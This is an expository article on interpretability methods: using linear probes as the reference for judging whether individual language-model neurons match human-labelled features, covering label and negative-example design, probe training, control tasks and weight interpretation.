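# Using linear probes as the reference when testing whether single neurons match named features

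## Neurons, named features and probes

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. They often study a single neuron, which is one number in such a list. For example, a researcher might notice that a neuron in a language model takes high values on French text and want to know whether it represents French text and nothing else. A common test is to train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to detect French from the activity of all the neurons in its layer, and then check how closely the neuron agrees with the probe.

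This comparison involves the human labels that mark which passages are French, the probe's output, and the neuron's activation. These can disagree even on ordinary text. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports neurons in the Pythia family of language models that activate almost only on French, but the French neuron it describes also fires on a French name in the middle of other text. An English sentence about François Mitterrand is therefore labelled "not French", but the neuron fires on his name. A probe trained on activations averaged over whole passages will probably output "not French", since one name barely moves the average, while a probe trained token by token might well output "French" at the name. The three can disagree without any of them being faulty, because the label records the language of the passage, the neuron may track something closer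 to "has to do with France", and the probe picks up whatever best predicted the labels in its training data.

### What the terms mean

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer of a transformer, the standard architecture, a block called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) multiplies the current vector for a token by a weight matrix and applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the product. The resulting vector a(x) is the layer's activation vector for the input x, and each of its d entries a_i(x) is a neuron. Gurnee and colleagues use "neuron" only for these entries, while other authors use it for any coordinate of any internal vector. By the narrower definition, the smallest Pythia model has about 12,000 neurons across all its layers, and the largest one Gurnee and colleagues studied has about 524,000.

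In newer models such as the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, the MLP is gated. Each neuron's value is a product σ(g_i)·u_i of two separate readings of the input, so it can be strongly positive or negative. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) show that positive and negative values correspond to roughly perpendicular input directions, and they count each such neuron as two features. A test that looks only at high positive values therefore misses the feature on the negative side.

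A direction is a vector v of length 1 in the d-dimensional activation space, and v·a(x) measures how far the activation a(x) extends along v. The direction of neuron i is the coordinate axis e_i, and any direction that does not lie along an axis combines two or more neurons.

"Feature" is harder to define. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They lean towards the last. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as the units of a network's representation that do not break down into simpler independent factors, and they warn that these units need not match human concepts. Testing neurons against labels requires a narrower definition,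 because somebody has to write the labels. A named feature is therefore a property of the input that people can recognise and label. For example, *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) labels French texts 1 and texts in other languages, such as German and Chinese, 0. It uses each neuron's average activation over the tokens of a text as the neuron's value for that text.

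A linear probe for the feature is the function

p(x) = sigmoid(w·a(x) + b)

where w holds one weight per neuron, b is a single number, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to bring p(x) close to the labels y(x), usually by minimising the cross-entropy −Σ[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. The language model itself stays fixed. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the probe's output is "yes" exactly when w·a(x) + b is above zero. The probe is therefore a flat boundary through activation space, and its weight vector w, the probe direction, stands perpendicular to that boundary and points to the French side.

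A k-sparse probe may use at most k neurons. With k = 1, the formula is sigmoid(w_i·a_i(x) + b), which amounts to a threshold on one neuron's activation. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) describes using such probes to search for neurons that detect German text, with 10,000 activation values per neuron on English text and 10,000 on German. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the neuron's firings that occur on inputs with the feature, and recall is the share of inputs with the feature on which the neuron fires.

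### Why a neuron might match a feature, and why many do not

The reason to look at single neurons at all is the MLP's nonlinearity. When one linear map produces a vector and another consumes it, one could multiply the vector by any invertible matrix M and the next weights by M⁻¹, and the model would have identical outputs but entirely different coordinates. There is therefore no reason to expect the individual coordinates of such a vector to mean anything. The nonlinearity prevents this change of coordinates because it acts on each coordinate separately, so a rotation before it gives a different result from a rotation after it. Elhage and colleagues call coordinates like these a privileged basis. Features that share a neuron also share its nonlinearity and so interfere with each other, which creates some pressure during training to keep them on separate neurons, though Elhage and colleagues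 are clear that features often fail to line up with the axes anyway.

Two studies provide evidence that the incentive has an effect. For compound words such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues trained one-neuron probes on the most promising neurons of a layer, then did the same after multiplying the activations by a random matrix. The real neurons predicted the feature better than the random mixtures did. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked in Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest set of units that accounts for the model's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They needed about 100 times fewer neurons than coordinates of the MLP's output, which is one linear map after the neurons. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the difference.

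A network may have too few dimensions to give each feature its own. A space of d dimensions holds only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. A network can use these to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues produced it in a toy network that had to compress five features into two numbers. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, on perpendicular directions, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72° apart, so a feature at strength 1 produces a false reading of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on each of its neighbours. A later nonlinearity can cut off readings that small, and features that are rarely present together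 rarely add up to a large error. But each of the two numbers is then a mixture of at least four features.

Neurons in such a network have to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes the pigeonhole argument that there are many more features than neurons, so the features cannot each have their own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found polysemantic neurons in the early layers of Pythia. They probed for 21 compound words and found many single neurons that separated the target from its near misses almost perfectly. On a much larger body of text, these neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Three of them added together isolated "social security" almost completely, although none did so alone.

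Shabalin and Piotrowski report much the same in current models, using 1,500 two-word phrases. The neurons chosen by sparse probing reached a mean AUC of 0.988, where AUC is the chance that a random example with the feature scores higher than a random one without it. But the target phrase appeared close to 0% of the time in the text that activated each neuron most strongly.

How interpretable neurons appear depends partly on which activations are examined. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compares 100 random neurons with 100 random latents of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's activations using a few active units out of many. It finds the neurons clearly less interpretable on average. Shabalin and Piotrowski find that neurons do about as well as similar learned units when only the highest activations count, but noticeably worse over the full range. A polysemantic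 neuron also doesn't prove superposition. Bereska and Gavves list other possible causes, including features that are few enough to each have their own neuron but aren't aligned with individual neurons, and redundancy caused by noise during training.

### The probe as a reference

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the word "probe" for a linear classifier attached to a layer of a network. They attached a separate probe to each layer of image-recognition networks without letting the probes influence the networks. In ResNet-50, a deep network, the probes' error on held-out images fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.94 after the first block to 0.31 after the last. Since no layer can add information about the image that the layer before it lacked, the probes were measuring how easily a linear classifier can separate the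 classes rather than how much information a layer contains.

Their probes measured whole layers. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, took the method down to neurons. They trained logistic-regression probes for properties such as part of speech on the activations of translation and language models, and sorted the neurons by the absolute size of their weights in the probe. To make the weights readable they added a penalty λ₁‖w‖₁ + λ₂‖w‖₂² to the loss. The first term pushes most weights to zero, while the second lets groups of correlated neurons keep their weights together. This is one of four ways in which a probe can serve as the reference for a neuron: its weights rank the neurons. (Later work on the language model BERT examined how far such rankings hold up.)

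A researcher can also compare the probe's direction with the neuron's. If the probe and the neuron belong to the same layer, the cosine between w and the axis e_i is w_i/‖w‖, so its absolute value ranks neurons in the same order as the absolute weights and only adds a fixed scale from 0 to 1. The comparison provides new information when the probe is trained on a different vector, such as the MLP's input, where the neuron's incoming weights are a direction in the same space as w. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) applies the idea to sparse autoencoder latents for sentiment in Gemma 2 2B. The latents closest to the probe direction were consistently among those that several selection methods ranked highest, but some low-ranked latents were also close to it.

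Probe outputs can also stand in for labels. The researcher trains the probe on a small labelled set, runs it over a large unlabelled one, and scores the neuron against the probe's yes-or-no answers. This saves labelling work, but the probe's mistakes affect the neuron's score. F1 stays the same when the predictions and the reference labels are swapped, so if the probe has an F1 of 0.90 against human labels, a neuron that matched those labels perfectly would score only 0.90 against the probe. A neuron that gave the same answers as the probe, including its errors, would score 1.

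Finally, the probe's accuracy can serve as the target for a neuron. This comparison favors the probe, because every one-neuron probe is also a full probe with all other weights at zero, so the best full probe always fits the training data at least as well as the best single neuron. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) reports a similar gap for sparse autoencoder latents in a model of protein structure. The probe for helices reached an F1 of 0.85 and the best single latent 0.73, while for strands the scores were 0.82 and 0.51. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) notes that a probe trains on the labels and can combine all 256 dimensions of that model's representation, and treats the probe's accuracy as the answer to a slightly different question.

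When human labels already exist, a probe is sometimes unnecessary. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) identifies language neurons without one, by counting how often each neuron activates on each language and keeping those whose activity concentrates on one or two. But labels alone cannot explain a poor score. Suppose a neuron reaches an F1 of 0.6 for French. If a probe on the same layer reaches 0.98, the layer encodes the distinction linearly, and the neuron encodes either part of it or something else. If the probe also reaches only 0.6, the problem may be the layer or the labels, and no other neuron in that layer is likely to do much better. A probe also provides a direction, which labels do not, and can classify unlabelled text.

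All of this works only as far as certain assumptions hold:

1. The labels capture the intended feature. Labels that only contrast German with English cannot tell a "German" neuron from a "not English" one, and the remedy lies in the choice of negative examples.

2. The probe has learned that feature and not a correlate. Dalvi and colleagues' probe for English parts of speech was 93.5% accurate on a translation model's activations. A baseline that gave each word its most frequent tag, and never touched the activations, was 91.6% accurate. A probe could get most of the way there by picking up which word it is dealing with.

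3. A linear readout is the right form. Elhage and colleagues argue that networks mostly represent features as directions, since a following layer can pick up a direction in a single step, but they grant that other forms are possible. A linear probe can miss a feature that the layer holds in one of those forms.

4. The model has one unit for the feature, at the same breadth. A neuron may cover only French nouns, or everything connected with France. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) finds that language models build many concepts by adding up groups of neurons, with the same neurons serving in several groups, in which case there is no single neuron to find.

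5. The model uses what the probe reads. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small digit-recognition network before any training, when its weights were still random, and the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% on the random features alone. That network had not learned to use anything. High probe accuracy is compatible with a model that ignores the feature, and to rule this out a researcher has to intervene, for instance by setting the neuron to zero and measuring what happens to the output.

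## Building the reference: labels, data and probe

A researcher makes most of the choices that determine a neuron's score before looking at any neuron. They write down what counts as the feature, collect inputs with and without it, decide whether to label tokens or whole passages, train the probe and test it. An error in any of these steps later appears as a disagreement between the neuron and the reference, and the researcher can't tell from the score alone whether the neuron or the reference caused it.

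### Defining the feature

A definition has to cover borderline cases, because each of them will get a label either way. In LaTeX, a markup language for scientific papers, Gurnee and colleagues counted the characters inside a subscript as having the feature "is a subscript", but not the symbols that open it. For programming languages they labelled whole files, so an English comment in a Python file counts as Python. Many of the code neurons they found do not fire in comments. If such a neuron were scored token by token against the file's label, it would lose recall only because the comments were labelled as Python.

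If no exact rule defines a feature, its labels need written criteria and a second opinion. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) labelled an assistant's reply "harmful" if following it could plausibly injure a person. Two language models had to agree with the intended label of each example, and Checkervarty checked 30–40% of the examples by hand.

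### Choosing the negative examples

Gurnee and colleagues use the feature "is a politician" to show how much the choice of negative examples matters. If the positive examples are names of politicians and the negatives are names of other people, everything political in the dataset is a politician. A probe that detects any political content, including the words "The Democratic Party", then makes no more mistakes than a probe that detects politicians. If the negatives are random tokens instead, few of them refer to a person, so a probe that detects people in general also does almost as well. To distinguish these probes, the dataset has to contain both people who are not politicians and political text that names no politician.

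The same gap makes a neuron's score on the data misleading. A neuron that fires on all political text has perfect precision on the first dataset. Its precision falls only when the negatives include other political text, such as a passage about tax policy.

Near misses are negatives that closely resemble the positives. For the compound word "social security", Gurnee and colleagues collected 2,000 snippets ending in the phrase, 4,000 ending in "social" followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in a different word followed by "security". For verb tense, they took the negatives from other verbs. For the numerators of fractions, they took half the negatives from denominators and half from random text. For facts about people, such as gender, they used only the activations on the surname, because a first name often reveals the person's gender.

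A good dataset includes both near misses and random text. The polysemantic compound-word neurons described earlier passed a test that used only near misses, which is too narrow. Random text alone is too lenient because its few look-alikes are outnumbered by thousands of easy negatives. Tested this way, a neuron for the titles of research papers reached an F1 above 0.95, although more than half of its activations were on other text.

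The positive examples also need variety. All the French text in Gurnee and colleagues' language dataset came from European Parliament proceedings, and they warn that their probes may have learned a style or topic along with the language. A probe trained on such data might fail on French recipes, and testing it on the same dataset could not reveal the failure.

### Tokens or passages

Some features, like "is a passive verb", belong to a single token, while others, like "is French", belong to a stretch of text. For the second kind, researchers often average the activations over the passage and give the probe one vector per passage. This is convenient but loses information about which tokens activate a neuron. A neuron with an activation of 1 on every French token has the same average as one with an activation of 5 on every fifth token and 0 on the rest, so if the second neuron fires only on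 nouns, the averaged data cannot show it. Gurnee and colleagues make this point about French nouns and verbs. They averaged activations to find candidate neurons, then recorded those neurons on every token.

Averaging also mixes in tokens that have little to do with the label. To reduce this for code, they left out the first 50 tokens of each file, which often contain a licence notice. Taking the maximum over the passage instead of the mean preserves short bursts of activity, but then one stray high activation can set the value for the whole passage.

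A third option is to read only the last token, on the assumption that the model has gathered the relevant information there. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used this readout to separate prompts that look like tests from prompts that look like real use. In five models, the probes did best in the middle-to-late layers. In a sixth, Nemotron3-49B, they were near chance in all but the first few layers. For that model, the study added a readout averaged over all the prompt's tokens. A failed probe at one position is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks the feature.

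The neuron and the reference have to use the same unit, whichever one the researcher picks. Scoring token-level firings against passage-level labels will produce disagreements that come only from the mismatch in units.

### Training the probe

The probe should read the same activations as the neuron. Many recent probes, including Checkervarty's, instead read the residual stream, the running sum of all earlier layers' outputs. Its coordinates are not neurons in the sense used here. Such a probe can supply probe labels, but its weights give no direct information about individual neurons.

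Minimising the cross-entropy often does not determine the probe's direction. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes on an image network with 50 positive and 50 negative images for each of 148 concepts. With so few examples and so many dimensions, a flat boundary could separate the training images perfectly for every concept. The loss then has no minimum, because doubling all the weights always lowers it, and the direction depends on the training algorithm. Stochastic gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest margin. Adam, a variant that adapts its step size for each weight, ends up with noticeably different weights.

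A penalty on the weights removes this ambiguity, but it also affects the direction. Suppose two neurons carry the feature and are exact copies. An L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, is smallest when the two share the weight equally, so the cosine between the probe direction and either neuron is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. With four copies it is 0.5. An L1 penalty, which adds up absolute weights, is the same however the copies divide the weight. If one neuron is even slightly more predictive than the other, it tends to get nearly all the weight, so its cosine is near 1 and the other neuron's is near 0. A low cosine under L2 may therefore mean only that several neurons carry the feature, and a zero weight under L1 doesn't show that a neuron is uninformative.

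The scale of the activations matters for the same reason. A neuron with large values needs only a small weight, so a penalty on the weights has little effect on it. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, standardised each coordinate first, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation s_i. A weight w_i learned on standardised values corresponds to w_i/s_i on the original ones, so the two sets of weights can rank neurons differently. Anyone who reports a ranking has to say which set they used.

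Class weights multiply the loss on one class, usually to make a rare positive class count as much as the negatives. If the log-odds of the feature are exactly linear in the activations, weighting changes only the offset b, not the direction. Real data rarely fit that well, so the direction changes somewhat too. Gurnee and colleagues used balanced weights throughout and note that a higher weight on the positive class favours recall over precision.

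The class-mean difference needs no training. The researcher subtracts the average activation without the feature from the average with it, and can put the cut-off halfway between the two averages along that direction. Each entry in the difference depends on only one neuron, whereas a logistic-regression weight also depends on the contributions of correlated neurons. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found the two directions approximately identical with 10 training examples but clearly different with 50. With more data, logistic regression kept improving but the class-mean difference did not. They attribute this to averaging. If a misleading cue is present in 99 of 100 positive examples, the one exception barely moves the mean, while a trained boundary can shift to fit it.

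The difference between class means is a simple way to find candidate neurons, and it works about as well as an L1-penalised probe. Gurnee and colleagues picked neurons by different methods, retrained a small probe on each selection and averaged the results over all their models and features. With one neuron, the class-mean difference gave an F1 of 0.832 and the L1 method gave 0.818. With eight neurons, the scores were 0.890 and 0.906, but the L1 method took about 27 times as long. A single neuron picked at random scored 0.573.

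### How many examples a probe needs

Two recent papers measure this for probes on language models, though neither is about neurons. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and for dishonest answers with 1 to 10 positives. Compared with a balanced training set, adding all available negatives raised the AUC by 0.045 for spam (1,750 negatives) and 0.055 for dishonesty (340 negatives). These are averages over the five best kinds of probe, so a researcher who must choose one kind in advance may gain less. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared, and it was slightly negative on text messages, a source of spam absent from the training data.

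They also had a language model write additional positive examples. Doubling the positives with generated examples helped about as much as doubling them with real ones. Using generated examples to increase the positives by a factor of 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to fit the style of the generated text.

Checkervarty studied why some features need more data than others by training probes on 10 to 590 generated conversations. The three features were whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply is harmful, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. A learning curve counted as saturated once no further doubling of the data raised AUC by more than 0.01. With detailed prompts for the generating models, the high-stakes probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT saturated at 110–170 examples. The instruction probes needed at least 350, and two of their four curves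 were still rising at 590.

The explanation is the variety of inputs each feature covers. Checkervarty divided each feature into kinds, such as unjustified refusals or replies that contradict a supplied document. For any one kind, a probe got half of its total gain from about 7 to 11 generated examples of that kind, regardless of the feature. Features differed in how well a probe trained on one kind worked on the others. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation reached an AUC of 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.80 for instruction-following. This suggests running a small trial before collecting data at scale, by listing the kinds of input the named feature covers, training a probe on one, and testing it on the rest.

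A stable AUC doesn't guarantee a stable direction, because many directions can rank the same examples equally well. A training set large enough to produce probe labels may be too small for interpreting the individual weights.

### Checks before the probe becomes a reference

A probe should at least be tested for accuracy on held-out examples from the same dataset, but this can't reveal flaws that the training and test examples share. Tsatsos ran a stricter test on probes for harmful requests. The training set, XSTest, pairs questions that use the same alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. Tsatsos held out whole groups of related questions so that the probes were never tested on wording they had trained on, then compared the probes with a classifier given only the prompt text. The probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher.

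Tsatsos then tried the probes on 2,474 prompts from other sources, including 655 harmful prompts and 1,319 benign ones that merely sound harmful. The probes' lead over the text classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and they flagged 29% to 42% of those benign prompts. Errors of this size are serious for a neuron test. If a neuron fired on exactly the harmful prompts, and the probe flagged all of those too, the neuron's recall against the probe's labels would be only 0.54 to 0.63, because the probe would also flag about 380 to 550 benign prompts.

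Near misses are most useful when they separate two properties that usually occur together. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) finds signs that some earlier truthfulness probes tracked compliance with instructions, and a probe whose training data included conflicts between truthfulness and compliance did far better.

The direction should also be stable across training samples. To check this, the researcher redraws the training data several times, retrains the probe, and computes the cosine between the resulting directions. Changing only the random seed is less informative, because logistic regression with an L2 penalty has a single best solution, which every seed should reach. Two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02, so a cosine of 0.5 is far above chance, but the directions are still 60° apart. The redrawn samples should overlap as little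 as possible. Tsatsos points out that any two of the eight training sets in that study share six of their seven groups, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

#### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with enough capacity can memorise the labels of individual words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it occurs. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one.

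They tested it on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with linear probes and with probes that have a hidden layer:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four perform about equally well on the real task. The large hidden layer gains only 0.1 points over the linear probe and memorises far more, which is a reason to prefer linear probes as a reference. But even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right, so linear probes can memorise too. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. In ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate than in the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

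A feature of a whole passage may have no recurring word to attach a random label to. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) instead shuffled the labels across the dataset ten times and averaged the results. If the test inputs share nothing with the training inputs, however, no probe can predict shuffled labels better than chance, so selectivity is just the margin over guessing. The control is more informative when it targets a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by using position alone. The control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any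 other link between states and labels. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A control for a French probe could similarly shuffle labels within each document source.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the premise behind selectivity, that success at predicting random word tags must come from the probe alone. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on that task, which made it the least selective of those compared, although the study's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats low selectivity as leaving open what the probe has used. High selectivity, in turn, does little to rule out correlates. For example, a probe for political content in general could easily pass the test when the researcher wanted one for politicians.

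### Accurate probes that miss their concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues designed an experiment for this last problem. They used ResNet50 and photographs in which every object's outline is marked. For each concept, they trained a logistic-regression probe and ran it on images without the concept until they had 50 false alarms. They then trained a second probe with those 50 images as its positive examples. For "car", these were scenes without cars, often with roads and buildings, that the first probe had misclassified as containing one.

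The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the false-alarm probes 74% on 100 real positives and 100 real negatives per concept. Guessing would give 50%. The mean cosine between the two probe directions for the same concept was 0.62. For comparison, the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a cosine of 0.44.

The 74% is strong evidence that a probe can reach respectable accuracy without its concept. The cosine is harder to interpret because both probes used the same negative images and the first probe was used to select the second one's positives, so some of the overlap follows from the procedure. The cosine does not show that 62% of an ordinary probe consists of background.

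The paper proposes three further measures. Hard accuracy is accuracy after replacing the background of each test image with a random one that lacks the concept. The segmentation score is the share of the probe's positive evidence that falls inside the object's outline. Augmentation robustness measures how little the probe's score changes under edits that keep the concept in place, such as mirroring the image or removing its colour. It equals 1 minus the average of |v·Δa|/‖Δa‖, where v is the probe direction scaled to length 1 and Δa is the change in activations caused by the edit.

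For probes trained on 50 positives and 50 negatives, repeated five times, the first two measures separate methods that accuracy alone would rank differently:

| Direction | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Class-mean difference | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 |
| Trained to match the object's outline | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |

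With random backgrounds, the two standard methods fall almost to chance. Part of that drop may occur because the pasted images look unlike anything in the training set, but the probe trained on outlines lost only about 4 points on the same images. The robustness values, which range from 0.908 to 0.996 for these methods, are useful only for comparing probes with each other, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions also scores close to 1.

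All three ideas carry over to text with some adaptation. Instead of changing the background, a researcher can change the context, for example by moving politicians' names into sentences about cooking and checking whether the probe still detects them. Instead of drawing an outline, the researcher marks the tokens that have the feature. A linear probe's score for an averaged passage is exactly the average of its scores for the tokens, so the researcher can calculate how much of a "yes" comes from the marked tokens and how much from the words around them. For robustness, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues mention spelling errors and capitalisation as changes that should not affect a language-model probe's output. They add that edits used in training no longer work as a test, so the researcher has to keep some in reserve.

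## Matching neurons to the probe's weights

Once a probe has passed these checks, the quickest way to find candidate neurons is to look at its weights. One training run gives every neuron in the layer a weight, and the researcher picks the neurons with the largest absolute weights, as Dalvi and colleagues did. But each neuron's weight depends on all the other neurons the probe can use, so a neuron can get a large weight without carrying any information about the feature, and an informative neuron can get a weight of zero.

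If a probe chooses among several labels, such as parts of speech, each neuron has one weight per label, and the ranking also depends on how the researcher combines these weights. Dalvi and colleagues' original ranking draws equally on every label. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that this can rank unimportant neurons too high. If one label has ten important neurons and another has two, the top ten places go to five neurons for each label, and three of the second label's five don't matter. Antverg and Belinkov instead sort neurons by their mean absolute weight across labels. The problem doesn't arise with a single yes-or-no feature.

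### Which activations each comparison needs

The absolute weight |w_i| and the absolute cosine |w_i|/‖w‖ both require a probe trained on neuron activations. Gurnee and colleagues take these activations just after the nonlinearity, because a linear map connects them to the residual stream, so weighted sums of them are meaningful in the rest of the network. A probe trained on the residual stream has no weights for neurons. In the smallest Pythia model, its weights correspond to the 512 coordinates of the residual stream, while each layer has 2,048 neurons.

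Such a probe can still be compared with a neuron through the neuron's own weights. In a standard MLP, neuron i computes

a_i = σ(u_i·r + b_i)

where r is the residual stream after normalisation, u_i holds the neuron's input weights and σ is the nonlinearity. The layer then adds a_i·v_i to the residual stream, where v_i holds the neuron's output weights. Both u_i and v_i have as many entries as the residual stream, so each can form a cosine with a probe trained in the right place:

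| Score | What the probe reads | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute weight, or cosine with the neuron's axis | Neuron activations after the nonlinearity | The probe relies heavily on the neuron |
| Cosine with the input weights | Normalised input to the MLP | The neuron and the probe read the input in similar ways |
| Cosine with the output weights | Residual stream after the MLP | The neuron raises the probe's score when its activation is positive |

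A neuron's input weights can be compared directly with the probe's weights because the neuron's pre-activation, u_i·r + b_i, has the same form as the probe's formula. A gated MLP has two input vectors per neuron, so the researcher has to say which one the cosine similarity refers to.

A neuron with activation a_i and output weights v_i contributes exactly a_i(w·v_i) to the score of a probe with weights w. This measures the neuron's effect on the score, not what makes it fire. For example, a neuron that fires only on the word "Paris" could have output weights close to the French direction.

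The cosines also need different baselines. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.02 with any given axis, but the largest across all 2,048 axes is about 0.08. For input weights in 512 dimensions, the largest across 2,048 random vectors is about 0.16. A top cosine of 0.15 would therefore be unusually high in the first case but not in the second. Since real weights aren't random, a better baseline is the top cosine recorded each time the probe is retrained on shuffled labels.

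### How an uninformative neuron gets a large weight

Suppose the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. The two classes have different means, μ₁ with the feature and μ₀ without it, but share a covariance matrix S, which records how much each neuron varies and how much each pair varies together. The log of the ratio between the two densities is

−½(a − μ₁)ᵀS⁻¹(a − μ₁) + ½(a − μ₀)ᵀS⁻¹(a − μ₀) = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀS⁻¹a + constant

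The quadratic terms cancel because both classes have the same S, which leaves a linear function of the activations. The best possible weights are therefore

w ∝ S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Multiplying by S⁻¹ is what makes a neuron's weight depend on the other neurons.

Take a layer with two neurons, and let z be 1 for French text and 0 for other text, at even odds. Both neurons also respond to how formal the text is, which is n:

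a₁ = z + n + e₁

a₂ = n + e₂

Here n has variance 1, e₁ and e₂ are small disturbances with variance 0.1 each, and all of these are independent. Neuron 2 responds only to formality and has the same distribution on French text as on any other text. Within each class, both neurons have variance 1.1 and their covariance is 1, so

S = [1.1, 1; 1, 1.1] and S⁻¹ = (1/0.21) × [1.1, −1; −1, 1.1]

The class-mean difference is (1, 0), so the best weights are proportional to (1.1, −1). The probe subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1, which removes most of the formality and leaves mainly z.

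| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, up to scale | 1.1 | −1 |
| Absolute cosine with the probe | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Class-mean difference | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation with the probe's score | 0.57 | 0 |
| Accuracy on its own | 68% | 50% |

The probe reaches about 87% accuracy and would lose 19 percentage points without neuron 2. But ranking neurons by weight would wrongly suggest that neuron 2 is nearly as much a French neuron as neuron 1, and the minus sign would wrongly suggest that it fires on text that isn't French. More training data would not help, because these are already the best weights. An L1 penalty would not reliably remove neuron 2 either, because the probe's accuracy depends so heavily on it.

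A small change to the example produces the opposite error. If neuron 2 also responds to French, with a₂ = 0.91z + n + e₂, it is about 67% accurate on its own, almost as good as neuron 1. But its weight in the best probe is almost exactly zero, because it adds nothing once the probe includes neuron 1.

The size of this effect depends on how correlated the neurons are. If two neurons have equal variances and a within-class correlation of ρ, and only the first carries the feature, the best weights are proportional to (1, −ρ). In the French example ρ is 0.91; if it were 0.3, neuron 2's absolute cosine with the probe's weights would drop to 0.29. With only two weakly correlated neurons, the risk of mistaking neuron 2 for a match is therefore fairly low. But in a layer with thousands of neurons, the probe can also combine many weakly correlated ones to cancel the same disturbance.

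### From weights to activation patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and drew maps of the weights. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn that a surgeon who used such a map to guide an operation could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue. In one of their examples, the first of two recording channels has a correlation of 0.83 with the experimental condition. The second is constructed to contain no information about the condition, and its correlation in their sample is only 0.04. The best classifier reaches 0.92 and gives the second channel twice the weight of the first.

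They distinguish a filter from an activation pattern. A filter is a set of weights for extracting a signal from the data, while a pattern records how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A probe's weights are a filter. To find out which neurons the feature appears in, the researcher needs the pattern. Haufe and colleagues prove that each linear filter has exactly one corresponding pattern, provided that whatever the pattern leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with the filter's output. For a single probe, up to scale, it is

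pattern = Σw

where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations, with both classes together. Each entry is the covariance between one neuron and the probe's score.

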